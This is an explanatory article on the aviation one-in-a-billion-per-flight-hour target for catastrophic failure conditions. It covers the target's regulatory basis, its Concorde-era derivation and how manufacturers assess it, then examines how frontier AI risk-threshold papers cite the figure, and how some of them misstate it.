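# The aviation one-in-a-billion catastrophic failure target in frontier AI debates

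## What does the aviation rule require, and where does one in a billion come from?

Aviation regulators' 10^-9 target limits the probability of each failure condition that could kill several people on a large passenger aircraft to about one in a billion per flight hour. Writers on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models and systems at a given time) cite the figure as proof that other industries hold catastrophic risk to strict limits, and sometimes as a standard that AI should meet. In that debate, the target is a risk threshold, which limits how likely a harm of a given severity may be. A capability threshold, by contrast, is a level of AI ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop.

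The aviation figure is much narrower than a maximum crash rate, though it is easy to mistake for one. It covers only half of what the rule requires for catastrophic failures.

### The rule and its vocabulary

The rule is section 25.1309 of title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, within part 25, the airworthiness standards for "transport category" airplanes, the legal class that includes airliners. A manufacturer has to show compliance before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) will issue a type certificate, the approval of a design. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a counterpart, CS 25.1309, and Sassofia (2024), an aviation training firm, describes its core requirements in nearly the same words as the American text. The FAA rewrote its rule in August 2024 to match Europe's as closely as it could (*System Safety Assessments*, 2024), partly because manufacturers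 that want approval in both the US and Europe have to satisfy both authorities.

The rule's probability limit applies to failure conditions, which are effects on the aircraft and its occupants caused by one or more failures or errors. A leaking valve is a failure, while loss of all pitch control, which leaves the pilots unable to raise or lower the nose, is a failure condition. Quite different sets of failures can cause the same condition, so the limit covers their combined probability.

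The FAA sorts failure conditions into five classes by severity, and more severe conditions must be rarer. The table shows the scheme from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the guidance that accompanies the rule.

| Class | Typical effect | Permitted likelihood | Average probability per flight hour, on the order of |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | No requirement |
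| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 10^-3 or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | Remote | 10^-5 or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, serious or fatal injury to a small number of people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | 10^-7 or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable | 10^-9 or less |

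From minor conditions upward, each step in severity costs a factor of 100.

The verbal terms have their own definitions, based on airplane lifetimes instead of the flight hours used for the numbers. A probable condition is expected to occur at least once in the life of each airplane. A remote condition is not expected to occur on every airplane, but may occur several times across a number of them. An extremely remote condition may occur a few times in the combined lives of all airplanes of the type. An extremely improbable condition is not expected to occur at all in those combined lives.

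In a safety assessment, "multiple" fatalities means two or more. In practice, a failure that kills one person is therefore classed as hazardous, and the guidance allows hazardous failures to be a hundred times as likely as catastrophic ones. While the FAA was drafting the 2024 rule, Transport Canada argued that any death should count as catastrophic. The FAA declined, saying the change would conflict with its own long-standing findings, industry practice and the European definition.

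From the start, regulators have applied the figure to equipment whose failures they thought they could count. Paragraph (b) of section 25.1309, which holds the probability requirements, leaves out much of what can bring down an airliner. It does not apply to engine rotors that burst through their casings, debris from propellers or jammed flight controls, which have their own rules. The strength of the airframe is also covered separately. The FAA says evacuations vary so much that it could not define scenarios in which a manufacturer might demonstrate a probability, so it exempts emergency evacuation equipment from paragraph (b) and requires particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations instead. It also does not think it feasible to put numbers on pilots' mistakes. Its definition of an external event, such as lightning or a bird strike, excludes sabotage.

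### No single failure, whatever its probability

Under the regulation, each catastrophic failure condition must be extremely improbable, and none may result from a single failure.

The ban on single failures comes from fail-safe design, which is older than any of the probabilities. A designer has to assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and arrange the aircraft so that no such failure is catastrophic. If losing one bolt would bring the aircraft down, the manufacturer cannot justify the design by proving that such bolts break once in a trillion hours. It has to add a second load path or otherwise change the design so that the aircraft survives the break.

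The FAA allows few exceptions. It will accept a single failure that could be catastrophic only in operating or weather conditions that are themselves extremely remote, or one so physically implausible that the agency agrees it will never happen. A service record free of such failures is not sufficient. The FAA's earlier guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (1988), says such experience "may be extensive, but it can never be enough."

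The FAA defines a "single failure" as any failure, or any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent of one another. A common-cause failure, in which one event disables several parts that were meant to be independent, therefore counts as single. The FAA's examples from 1988 include fragments of a burst rotating part, a local fire, leaking fluid that contaminates equipment, counterfeit components and human error. If three hydraulic systems run through the same bay, losing them all to a fire there counts as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they would fail independently.

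The probability requirement applies only after all this, and mostly to combinations of independent failures. Manufacturers estimate these probabilities with data on how often parts fail and with fault trees, diagrams that work back from an unwanted event to the basic failures behind it. This division of work is sensible because multiplying failure rates can miss a shared cause. Two independent channels that each fail once in 100,000 hours will both fail in the same one-hour flight about once in ten billion flights, well within the target. But if some overlooked event disables both together once in ten million hours, the true risk is a thousand times the calculated figure.

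Since 2024 the American rule has also dealt directly with latent failures, those that nobody detects when they occur. If a backup pump fails unnoticed, the aircraft may fly for months one failure away from disaster. The FAA requires manufacturers to eliminate significant latent failures as far as practical and, where they cannot, to minimise how long they can persist.

A stricter test applies where two failures are enough to cause a catastrophe and either could go undetected for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that adding more fault tolerance is impractical. It must also show that, once a latent failure is present, the remaining chance of catastrophe is remote (10^-5 per flight hour in the guidance). Finally, the probabilities of the latent failures that could combine with any given active failure must add up to no more than 1 in 1,000. A design exactly at those last two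 limits would have a catastrophe probability of around 10^-8 per flight hour, which is ten times too high, so the manufacturer must still show that catastrophe is extremely improbable.

### The words are law and the number is guidance

The figure of one in a billion appears in Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B, which the FAA issued on 30 August 2024, three days after it published the rule. The rule itself does not contain the figure. Section 25.1309 uses the words "extremely improbable", and section 25.4 defines them in terms of the life of the fleet. An advisory circular describes one acceptable way of showing compliance. The FAA states at the start of this one that it does not have the force of law, that manufacturers use it voluntarily, and that the agency will consider other methods. A calculation that meets the figure is some evidence of compliance but may not be sufficient.

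The FAA does put numbers in regulations, and the rule itself contains the limit of 1 in 1,000 on latent failures. During the rulemaking, Bombardier, the aircraft maker, and Garmin, which makes avionics, asked the FAA to define the terms in guidance, where it could change them more easily. Brazil's regulator wanted the definitions in a different part of the code. The FAA put the verbal definitions in part 25 because the new rule text needed them, but kept the numerical ranges in the circular.

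The target is also less strict than it sounds when people quote it. The FAA writes "on the order of" 10^-9, and for the two rarest categories it says that phrase could cover a factor of three. A calculated 3 x 10^-9 can therefore pass, and the agency may accept a larger factor case by case, because many details of method affect results at these low probabilities.

The target applies to the average probability per flight hour, which is the number of times a failure condition is expected to occur over the operating life of all airplanes of the type, divided by the total hours they will fly. In practice, engineers calculate the probability of the failure condition on a typical flight and divide it by the flight's length in hours. If a typical flight lasts five hours and the chance of losing pitch control on it is four in a billion, the average is 0.8 in a billion per hour, and the design meets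 the target.

### From one in a million to one in a billion

The FAA recounts the origin of the figure in an appendix to the 2024 circular. In the 1960s, British authorities working to certify Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours, or 10^-6. They roughly estimated that hazards from the design of aircraft systems accounted for 10% of those accidents. A new aircraft should therefore have a severe accident from its systems less than once in ten million flight hours, or 10^-7.

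That was a budget for the whole aircraft, and it proved awkward to use. To know whether a design was within it, somebody had to analyse every hazard in every system and add up the results, and the British authorities found during Concorde's certification that this was onerous and not very practical. So they assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions arising from its systems and gave each an equal share:

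10^-6 (severe accidents per flight hour) x 0.1 (share due to systems) ÷ 100 (assumed conditions) = 10^-9

Engineers could now check each condition against its own limit without waiting for the rest of the aircraft.

The accident rate was based on experience, but the 10% was a rough estimate and the figure of 100 conditions was chosen for convenience. *System Design and Analysis*, published by the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), the European body whose requirements preceded EASA's, gives the same derivation and describes the number of conditions as "assumed, arbitrarily". The derivation also depends on a value judgement. The JAA thought it reasonable that systems in new aircraft should not cause serious accidents more often than systems in existing aircraft did. The benchmark was therefore the safety record of the time, and neither account starts from what passengers or the public would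 accept.

The last step divides a fixed total allowance for the aircraft, 10^-7, by the guessed number of catastrophic conditions, so the limit for each condition depends on that guess. If the British had assumed 10 conditions, the limit for each would have been 10^-8 (one in a hundred million), and with 1,000 it would have been 10^-10 (one in ten billion).

Regulators have since held the limit for each catastrophic condition at 10^-9 per hour, so the total risk the limit allows depends on how many such conditions an aircraft has. An aircraft with 10 conditions, all exactly at the limit, would have a combined risk of about 10^-8 per hour. One with 1,000 would have a combined risk of about 10^-6, as high as the entire severe accident rate from which the British began, even though each condition would still meet the limit. In real designs, many conditions may fall well below the limit, but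 the limit by itself does not cap the total.

Concorde's own standard did not include the one-in-a-billion figure. It gave numerical probabilities to the lesser classes of hazard but deliberately gave none to the catastrophic class, because under the fail-safe philosophy no foreseeable single failure should be catastrophic, however improbable. It did cap the combined probability of all catastrophic conditions at 10^-7. The limit of 10^-9 on each condition came when the British authorities carried Concorde's requirements over into the general British Civil Airworthiness Requirements. There, the limit served to apportion the risk from combinations of failures. The FAA notes that even in those requirements it did not apply to single failures with catastrophic outcomes.

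### Virtually never, for a fleet of a hundred

The fullest British account is Lloyd and Tye's *Systematic safety* (1982), a book the Civil Aviation Authority published in London. Tye and Lloyd had also written a magazine series on the subject, and in *Is it Safe?* (1981) they told working engineers that the probability methods involved were generally quite simple. *Systematic safety* is long out of print, but Peter Ladkin, a system safety specialist based in Germany, quoted its key passage on an engineers' mailing list, in a thread titled *Difference between software reliability and astrology* (2024).

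In that passage Lloyd and Tye explain that catastrophic effects from system failures should "virtually never occur in the whole fleet life". They then check whether a rate of 10^-9 per hour meets that standard. Suppose the safety assessment of an aircraft type identifies as many as 100 catastrophic effects, each at 10^-9 per hour, for a total of 10^-7 per hour. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, accumulates 300,000 hours annually, so one of the 100 effects might appear about once in 30-odd years, which they judge to be close to "virtually never". Any particular effect would appear, on average, less than once in 3,000 years.

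Lloyd and Tye give the figure a second justification. The FAA and the JAA describe dividing an overall risk budget from the top down, while Lloyd and Tye start with the resulting figure and check whether it matches the wording of the requirement. The two justifications are consistent for the fleets Lloyd and Tye had in mind.

The numerical limit and the verbal definition agree less well for later fleets. Ladkin points out that Boeing has delivered more than 11,000 737s, though not all are still flying. If 10,000 aircraft each fly the same 3,000 hours a year, the fleet logs 30 million hours annually. A hundred conditions at the limit would then produce about three catastrophes a year. A single condition at the limit would occur about once in 33 years, which is within the time such a family of aircraft stays in service, so it would meet the numerical limit but not the definition. (The 737 spans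 several generations with different systems, so this calculation is an illustration, not an estimate of the actual risk.) For a fleet this large, the verbal requirement is stricter than the numerical one because it covers the whole fleet. The FAA asks a manufacturer to show, conservatively, that the condition is not anticipated on any of the airplanes covered by the type certificate, however many there are.

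Even specialists forget where the factor of 100 came from. Ladkin was answering Phil Koopman, an American software safety researcher, who had guessed that somebody roughly calculated the figure from fleet hours and who vaguely remembered an allowance of 10 failure conditions per aircraft. The guess about fleet hours was close to Lloyd and Tye's cross-check. The British had assumed 100 failure conditions, though, and with 10 the same budget would have given a limit ten times looser.

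### The American circulars of 1982, 1988 and 2024

The American requirement was also first stated in words rather than numbers. Regulators were using "extremely remote" in the Civil Air Regulations by 1945, and two sections of part 25 still use that phrase in its old sense, which the FAA equates with today's "extremely improbable". In those years, aircraft systems generally had to meet the "single fault" criterion. In 1970 the FAA revised section 25.1309 to cover multiple faults as well and added probabilistic terms, without giving them numerical values. It made the revision because systems were becoming more complex and more of them were critical to safety.

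Those came twelve years later, in the first circular on the section, the FAA's *System Design Analysis* (1982). It adopted the substance of the British scheme, including 10^-9 for "extremely improbable", which it explained as so unlikely that engineers need not consider the event ever to occur, unless they judge otherwise. The FAA later described its purpose as making sure that the spread of safety-critical systems did not raise the probability of a catastrophic accident.

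The 1982 circular classified functions as non-essential, essential or critical, whereas the British had classified hazards. A function was critical if its failure could prevent the aircraft from continuing to fly safely and land. Failure conditions caused by the loss of critical functions had to be "extremely improbable". For essential functions they had only to be "improbable", meaning on the order of 10^-5 or less. That range spans four orders of magnitude before it reaches the critical limit, and the FAA told manufacturers to agree on an acceptable level within it case by case. The agency also described its ranges as overlapping goals, because probability estimates are inexact.

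In June 1988 the FAA replaced the first circular with a second, 25.1309-1A, which kept the same probability figure for catastrophic failure conditions. The FAA now classified failure conditions themselves as minor, major or catastrophic, and explained the fail-safe concept in full. It also put slightly less emphasis on calculation. In 1982 it had said that each catastrophic condition would generally need a quantitative analysis. By 1988 it expected a suitable mix of quantitative and qualitative analysis, and sometimes accepted engineering judgement backed by the service record of very similar systems.

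Europe and the United States aligned their texts in the same decade, with one substantive difference. The JAA kept the British "hazardous" class between major and catastrophic. The FAA guidance had only an implied "severe major" category in its place, and did not include a formal hazardous class for the next 36 years.

Regulators were slow to close that gap. An advisory committee began work on harmonising section 25.1309 in 1996, and EASA included the committee's recommendations in the first issue of CS-25 in October 2003. Another working group, set up in 2006 because earlier groups had disagreed about how to handle latent failures, reported in 2010. EASA adopted that group's advice in January 2020. The FAA proposed its own version in December 2022 and published the final rule on 27 August 2024.

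The 2024 circular added the hazardous class to American guidance, giving the table its current form, and changed the definition of the catastrophic class. In 1988 a catastrophic condition was one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. It is now one that would cause multiple fatalities, though a note says that a condition that prevents safe flight and landing still normally counts. So a system failure that kills two passengers on an aircraft that lands intact is now catastrophic, though it might not have been under the 1988 wording.

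## How do aircraft makers show that a failure is that unlikely?

Aircraft makers calculate failure rates of one in a billion rather than observing them. They start from the failure rates of individual parts, which are much higher and easier to measure, and support the result with other analyses, some of them qualitative. Engineers call this process a safety assessment. The standard manual is ARP4761, which the engineering body SAE International last revised in December 2023. The FAA accepts the manual's methods when manufacturers apply them correctly but does not require them.

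### Listing functions and how they could fail

Aircraft makers start early in a project with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list what the aircraft and its systems have to do, such as slowing the aircraft on the runway or showing the pilots its speed. They work out what would happen if each function were lost or went wrong in some other way, and assign each failure condition to one of the five severity classes. A blank speed display and one that shows a believable but wrong speed are different failure conditions, and the wrong speed may be more dangerous because the pilots might act on it.

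A system's inner workings matter little at this stage, which makes complicated equipment easier to assess. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts wind shear, a sudden change in wind speed or direction. The software may be complex, but its potential failures are limited to false alerts, misleading information and loss of the ability to predict wind shear.

Engineers also have to consider functions together, because two conditions that are minor or major separately can be catastrophic in combination. The FAA describes this work as necessarily qualitative and says that it takes experienced judgement to make the list of failure conditions complete. If a condition is missing from the list, engineers won't set a limit for it or calculate its probability in later steps.

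Severity can also depend on what the manufacturer expects of the pilots, because a failure that the crew can spot and correct may be classed as less severe. Engineers assume that pilots will respond correctly if specialists judge that they will recognise the warning and that the response will not overload them. They do not assign the crew a failure rate. In 2020, after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Congress told the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and of pilots' response times.

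The severity class then determines how much analysis the manufacturer does. A minor condition needs no calculation. For a major one, a design review and a good service history on similar aircraft are often enough. A catastrophic condition usually requires a detailed, partly numerical analysis, but if the installation is very simple and conventional, the FAA may accept engineering judgement alone, without a calculated probability.

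### Tracing the causes

One way engineers look for causes is a failure modes and effects analysis, which starts with the parts. A valve, for example, might stick open, stick closed or leak. Engineers trace the effects of each fault on the system and then on the aircraft.

The FAA says that an exhaustive part-by-part analysis is not practical for modern equipment built from microchips. Engineers instead analyse what such a unit does, and can make up for the lost detail with cautious assumptions, for example that every way the unit can fail leads to the failure condition in question. They also tend to record only the most common ways a part fails. The FAA warns that rarer ones, such as an intermittent short circuit that prevents a monitor from detecting a fault, can defeat an otherwise safe design.

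A fault tree starts with the failure condition at the top and works back to its possible causes. If several failures must all happen to cause it, engineers join them with an "AND" gate and, provided the failures are independent, multiply their probabilities. If any one failure is enough, they use an "OR" gate and, for rare events, add the probabilities.

Engineers use the finished fault tree to find the "minimal cut sets", the smallest combinations of basic failures that are enough to cause the condition at the top. If a catastrophic condition has a cut set with only one member, a single failure can cause it, and the design is normally unacceptable even if that failure is unlikely.

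Engineers draw the first fault trees while they can still change the design, and use them to divide the permitted probability of failure among the subsystems. They repeat the analysis on the final design.

### Finding the failure rates

Each basic failure in the tree needs a probability, which usually comes from a failure rate. Where possible, the FAA wants these rates to come from the service history of the same or similar components in the same or similar conditions, and to include failures from every cause.

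The standard calculation assumes that a part fails at a constant rate. Parts often fail at a higher rate when they are new, because of manufacturing defects, and again when they wear out. Engineers use the steady rate between those periods, which remains valid only if airlines replace parts before they wear out. Replacement times can therefore be part of the argument that the aircraft is safe.

Some fault trees also include events outside the system, for which the FAA publishes accepted probabilities. It puts the chance of a fire in a cargo compartment at 4 x 10^-8 per flight. For flight conditions that result in a stall, it lists both an older figure of 10^-5 per flight and a figure 200 times lower, 5 x 10^-8, from the Netherlands Aerospace Centre.

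The FAA acknowledges that data on component failures are usually too imprecise for accurate estimates, and it tells manufacturers to account for this conservatively. If they cannot validate a critical assumption, they should add margin to the design or the analysis, or show that the conclusion holds across the plausible range of values. For a new kind of system, a manufacturer might start with frequent checks and lengthen the intervals between them once it has service data.

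EASA also allows an exception when meeting the 10^-9 target for a catastrophic condition is not technically or economically practicable. The manufacturer must use well-proven design and construction methods, calculate the probability of each failure condition, and show that the probabilities of all catastrophic conditions caused by systems add up to no more than about 10^-7 per flight hour. The British derived the 10^-9 target from this whole-aircraft limit. The FAA's list of objectives for catastrophic conditions has no such exception.

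### Redundancy and hidden failures

The calculation can reach one in a billion because multiplying small probabilities gives much smaller ones. Suppose that either of two channels can control the aircraft, that each fails once in 100,000 hours (10^-5 per hour), and that the crew checks both before every five-hour flight. The probability of losing a given channel during the flight is 5 x 10^-5, and if the channels are independent, the probability of losing both is:

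(5 x 10^-5) x (5 x 10^-5) = 2.5 x 10^-9 per flight

Dividing by five hours gives 5 x 10^-10 per flight hour, which is half the permitted figure, even though neither channel alone comes close to one in a billion.

The result depends heavily on how often mechanics check the parts. Suppose that the second channel is a backup whose failure goes unnoticed until mechanics test it every 500 hours. The probability that it has failed reaches 0.005 by the end of that interval and averages 0.0025 over the interval. Multiplying this average by the first channel's failure rate gives 2.5 x 10^-8 per hour, which is 25 times the target, even though the parts are as reliable as before.

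Engineers use a part's exposure time, which is the period between one confirmation that the part is working and the next. They calculate the probability of the failure condition on each flight in the inspection cycle, average those probabilities, and divide by the length of an average flight.

*Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B*, a MathPages article by one of the people who updated ARP4761, argues that the FAA garbled the formula for this averaging between its 2022 draft and the final circular. The draft averaged the probabilities for all the flights. For hidden failures, the final version instead divides the probability for one unspecified flight by the total number of flights.

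MathPages suggests that the agency probably wanted to count how often a hidden failure arises instead of how often an aircraft flies with one, and argues that this would be a mistake. For example, if a hidden failure arises seven times in the life of a fleet, the fleet makes 70 flights one failure away from catastrophe if it lasts ten flights each time, but 70,000 if it lasts 10,000 flights. This is a sound objection to using the rate alone. Manufacturers can propose to keep using the older formula, which EASA retains, because the circular describes only one acceptable method.

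Some failures matter only in one phase of flight, such as landing. The FAA does not let manufacturers average the risk of these failures over a long flight, so it divides the probability per flight by one hour, whatever the flight's length. If a ten-hour flight has a 5 x 10^-9 chance of such a failure, this method gives 5 x 10^-9 per hour, while ordinary averaging would give 5 x 10^-10. MathPages objects that dividing by flight length is meant to compare aircraft fairly by deaths per passenger mile, and that the FAA's exception conflicts with European practice.

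### Checking that failures are independent

The two-channel calculation would not hold if the channels shared a weakness. If 1% of each channel's failures came from something that disabled both, the aircraft would lose both at a rate of 10^-7 per hour, 100 times the target. Adding a third channel with the same weakness would not help. The probability of losing all three to independent failures would fall to 2.5 x 10^-14 per hour, but the shared cause would still disable them all at a rate of 10^-7 per hour.

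This two-channel design would meet the target only if shared causes accounted for no more than one in 20,000 of each channel's failures. At that limit, a shared cause would disable both channels about once in two billion hours, so service data would be of little use in confirming that the design meets the limit. Manufacturers therefore have to look for shared causes in the design itself.

The FAA describes three kinds of study for this. In a zonal safety analysis, engineers check each area of the aircraft for equipment that could interfere with its neighbours and for places where a maintenance error could affect several systems. They look at details such as how installers might route and support a bundle of wires.

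In a particular risk analysis, engineers trace everything that one outside event, such as a bird strike, burst tyre, lightning strike or fluid leak, could damage. In a common mode analysis, they check whether the failures whose probabilities they multiplied together in the fault tree really are independent. Two computers in separate bays may still contain resistors from the same faulty batch, depend on the same sensor or have the same mistake in their specifications.

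These studies usually lead to a design change, such as moving a pipe or separating power supplies. The FAA treats a shared cause that could bring down the aircraft as a single failure, so a manufacturer normally can't justify leaving one in the design by estimating that its probability is low.

### A worked example

Appendix D of the FAA's 2024 circular has an example of an unnamed catastrophic condition on an aircraft whose average flight lasts 2.5 hours. Seven combinations of failures can cause the condition. Labels beginning with A mark active failures, which somebody notices within one flight, and labels beginning with L mark latent ones.

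For an active failure, the probability is the hourly rate multiplied by 2.5 hours. A001 has a rate of 10^-7 per hour, so its probability is 2.5 x 10^-7 per flight. For a latent failure, the multiplier is the time between checks. L001 has a rate of 4 x 10^-6 per hour and can go undetected for 1,000 hours, so its probability is 4 x 10^-3.

| Combination | Probabilities multiplied | Result per flight | Separate limits on latent failures |
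|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A001 and L001 | 2.5 x 10^-7 x 4 x 10^-3 | 10.00 x 10^-10 | Broken |
| 2. A002 and L003 | 5 x 10^-5 x 1 x 10^-5 | 5.00 x 10^-10 | Broken |
| 3. A004 and L003 | 2.5 x 10^-5 x 1 x 10^-5 | 2.50 x 10^-10 | Broken |
| 4. A004 and L005 | 2.5 x 10^-5 x 1 x 10^-5 | 2.50 x 10^-10 | Met |
| 5. A002 and A005 | 5 x 10^-5 x 2.5 x 10^-6 | 1.25 x 10^-10 | Not applicable (no latent failure) |
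| 6. A003 and L004 | 1.625 x 10^-6 x 1 x 10^-6 | 0.02 x 10^-10 | Met |
| 7. A002, L001 and L002 | 5 x 10^-5 x 4 x 10^-3 x 5 x 10^-4 | 1.00 x 10^-10 | Not applicable (three failures) |
| Total | | 22.27 x 10^-10 | |

Dividing the total by 2.5 hours gives about 8.9 x 10^-10 per flight hour, just below the target. This estimate is conservative because it assumes, for each latent failure, that every flight is the last before a check. Averaging over the whole interval between checks would roughly halve it.

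The design still does not comply, because combinations 1, 2 and 3 break the separate limits on latent failures. One of these limits caps the probability of the latent failure at 1 in 1,000. EASA explains that this restricts how long an aircraft may fly one failure away from catastrophe. The probability of L001 reaches 4 in 1,000, so on the last flight before a check, about one aircraft in 250 would already have this failure, and A001 alone would then cause a catastrophe. Checking every 250 hours instead of every 1,000 would bring the probability of L001 down to the limit.

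Combinations 2 and 3 exceed the other limit, which applies to the risk that remains once a latent failure is present. If L003 has already occurred, either A002 or A004 will complete a catastrophic combination. Their rates add up to 3 x 10^-5 per hour, and the limit is on the order of 10^-5. More frequent checks would lower the overall probability of catastrophe but not this remaining risk, which is calculated as if L003 has already occurred. The manufacturer would need better parts, more redundancy or a monitor that reveals L003 within one flight.

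The FAA's table contains errors, though they do not affect these conclusions. It lists the failure rates of L003 (in combination 2) and L005 (in combination 4) as 10^6 per hour when they should be 10^-6. The probabilities beside them make sense only with the negative exponent, which also appears in the FAA's *Draft AC 25.1309-1B* (2022). Two notes in the final table also label probabilities per flight as probabilities per hour.

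The draft used the same failure rates with a one-hour flight and got 8.6 x 10^-10 per flight hour. The small difference comes almost entirely from combination 5, the only one with only active failures. On a longer flight, each of these failures has more time to occur, so the probability that they all occur rises faster than the flight's length.

### Design errors and software

These calculations cover parts that stop working as intended. A design mistake is different because every aircraft of the type may have it from its first flight, and it can cause trouble whenever the right conditions arise. The FAA says that errors may cause failures but are not failures themselves, and it describes component failure rates as applying to hardware. Under these definitions, a programming mistake has no number to enter in the fault tree, although the FAA does not say outright that software has no failure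 rate.

For simple systems, manufacturers can find design errors by testing exhaustively and inspecting the result. For complex or highly integrated systems, the FAA says, this may be impossible because nobody can identify every state the system could be in, or impractical because there would be too many tests. (Whether any feasible amount of testing could establish a failure rate as low as 10^-9 is a further problem.)

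For such systems, manufacturers can use development assurance, a planned and systematic effort to find and correct errors while specifying, building and checking a system. They define the system's requirements, including those that arise from interactions with other systems, and confirm that these are complete and correct. They then verify that the design meets the requirements and keeps faults from spreading. SAE International's ARP4754 covers this work for aircraft and their systems. DO-178C, from the standards body RTCA, covers software, and its companion DO-254 covers electronic hardware.

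The amount of effort depends on the harm an error could contribute to. Level A, the most demanding, applies to catastrophic failure conditions, level B to hazardous ones, and so on down to level E for those with no safety effect. The level describes how rigorously the developers worked, and they don't have to measure a failure rate to achieve it. Level A therefore doesn't mean that software fails less than once in a billion hours, even though level A and the 10^-9 target both apply to catastrophic conditions.

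Aircraft still need redundancy even with development assurance, but identical copies of a program offer little protection against a mistake they all contain. When manufacturers assign assurance levels, EASA lets them take credit for functions or components that separate teams developed independently.

Much of this work depends on judgement, as it does for flight controls. In an aircraft with mechanical controls, EASA says, engineers can usually sort failures into a few categories, such as jams and disconnections, and identify the worst cases. In fly-by-wire aircraft, computers pass the pilots' commands to the control surfaces, so failures can also include frozen data, overloaded processors or corrupted sensor signals. EASA does not consider the usual handling tests sufficient to show how the control software will behave in every foreseeable situation. It asks manufacturers for a strategy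 that covers changes between control modes, severe manoeuvres, bad weather and multiple failures, and relies on engineering judgement to decide whether that strategy is adequate.

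## Who has cited the figure in the AI debate, and to argue what?

Most writers who bring the 10^-9 target into the AI debate mention it only in a sentence or a table row. They use it to argue that other industries have explicit limits on catastrophic risk, that public authorities set those limits, and that the risks people attribute to AI far exceed them. The first two arguments would work as well with a different number. The third compares AI risk with a specific number, but the people who make it often use one from an industry other than aviation. None of the writers discussed here proposes one in a billion per hour as the limit for frontier AI.

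### The citations from 2020 to 2026

An early use of the figure, in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), predates the frontier AI debate. The paper, which is about how companies can audit their own algorithms, calls the limit of one failure in a billion hours of use for critical aerospace systems "an underappreciated engineering marvel". It uses the figure to praise the industry's methods, such as failure modes and effects analysis, and argues that AI developers should learn from them.

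At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to say at what point severe risks from their models would become intolerable. Companies that already had thresholds had mostly chosen capability thresholds. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, examined the alternative, risk thresholds, and gave aviation as their first example. In the US, they wrote, the limit for "failure conditions which would prevent continued safe flight and landing" is one in a billion per flight hour. Their second example was British nuclear power, where a member of the public's risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. They consider regulators the most legitimate actors to set such limits for AI, but want companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds until risk estimates improve.

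In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compared AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation for the International Center for Future Generations, a think tank. Their study is undated, but they list the 2023 US executive order on AI among existing measures, so they probably wrote it before the White House revoked that order in January 2025. They say that the FAA uses numerical thresholds to keep the probability of "critical system failures" below one in a billion flight hours. Their main conclusion is that in the other sectors, government agencies commonly define acceptable risk and companies have to show that they meet it, while AI relies mostly on companies governing themselves.

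Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) wrote *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. They argued that regulators should set society's tolerance for AI risk through democratically legitimate processes. They gave the example of aviation, where the FAA, "rather than individual companies", sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents at less than one per billion flight hours. They said that AI developers set a tolerance only implicitly, through the safeguards they choose, and that most outsiders cannot tell what it is.

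In September 2025, Zamalloa-Chion (2025) cited the figure in *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk*, a post on LessWrong, a forum with many readers who worry about AI. The post, later retitled *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, collects numerical safety limits for buildings, dams, cars, aircraft, rockets, nuclear plants and carcinogens. It puts them on one logarithmic scale, where the aviation target is about -9 and a 10% chance is about -1. Zamalloa-Chion concludes that many people are too comfortable with probabilities of human extinction far above the limits that protect individual lives.

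Three months later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, published *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil risk assessor. The essay draws on oil refining, spaceflight and the Manhattan Project to reach a similar conclusion, but does not cite the aviation figure. It is part of a series in which authors speak only for themselves.

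Two papers cited the figure in April 2026. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) repeated both of Koessler and colleagues' examples, with credit. They contrasted the limits with capability thresholds, which in their view mostly capture whether harm is possible and often neglect outside factors, such as who might misuse a model. Developers then find it harder to justify their safeguards because they have not tied them to any concrete accident.

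Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, focused on narrower systems, such as automatic braking in cars. They cited a limit of 10^-9 per operating hour for functions such as flight control as proof that regulators can set verifiable numerical limits for very complex systems. They want a public authority to set an acceptable failure probability for high-risk AI and define the range of inputs over which it applies. Statistical tests would then show whether a system complies.

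The most recent and most cautious use of the target is in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026). Navaie cites it to argue for stricter standards of evidence, and in the next sentence warns against applying the number itself to AI.

The literature is small, and its authors overlap. Ziosi and colleagues took their wording from Koessler and colleagues, and Henry Papadatos of SaferAI co-wrote both the Campos and the Ziosi papers. Repeated citations are therefore weak evidence of how many people have independently examined the aviation rule and found it a good model for AI.

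### A limit on failure conditions, quoted as an accident rate

Koessler and colleagues describe the target accurately, although a reader could take their plural "failure conditions" to mean all such conditions together. Campos and colleagues misstate it by quoting the FAA's 1988 definition of a catastrophic failure condition as a definition of catastrophic accidents, which turns a limit on each condition into a limit on all accidents.

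Under the assumptions behind the British derivation, an aircraft type could fully comply and still have a severe accident from any cause about once every million flight hours, a thousand times as often as Campos and colleagues suggest.

Real accident rates also rule out their reading. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* gives a worldwide rate of one commercial airline accident per two million flights. Even if those flights averaged five hours, that would be one accident in ten million hours, or 100 times the supposed maximum. (Not all of those accidents were catastrophic, but a few per cent of them would be enough to exceed it.)

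Campos and colleagues add that the limit equals one catastrophic event per 114,155 "plane years". That figure is right only if the aircraft flies continuously, because they divide a billion hours by the 8,760 hours in a year. At the 3,000 flying hours a year that Lloyd and Tye assumed, a billion hours is about 333,000 years of service for one aircraft.

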